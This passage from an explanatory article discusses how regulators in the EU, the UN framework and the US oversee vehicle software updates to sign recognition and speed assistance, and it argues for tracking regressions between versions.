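Speed-limit signs could provide better field data. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which determines the speed limit and helps the driver keep to it. These systems can use a camera, a map or both. If manufacturers recorded the camera's reading separately and compared it with the true limit on the same roads before and after each update, they could count the errors each update fixed and introduced. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would be less useful,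 because a correct map can hide a misread sign, and an outdated map can cause an error even when the camera reads the sign correctly.

### What the rules ask of updates

UN Regulation 156, which applies in the European Union and many other countries, requires carmakers to have a management system for software updates. They must document each version, assess whether an update affects safety or the vehicle's approval, and involve the approval authority if it affects the approval. UN Regulation 155 requires a similar system for cybersecurity, under which carmakers assess risks, take measures against them and monitor for attacks on vehicles already in use. Neither regulation sets a minimum accuracy for recognizing signs under attack or a limit on negative flips.

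ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, gives more specific guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, including training data, testing and monitoring after release. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules scheduled a regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026. Drafts required manufacturers to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe and to report on its performance in use.

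The United States does not apply the UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. Under either approach, regulators could ask for a list of the situations that the old version handled correctly but the new one does not. For Waymo's August release, that list would have been more informative than an average over millions of miles, if the tests had included enough stopped school buses.
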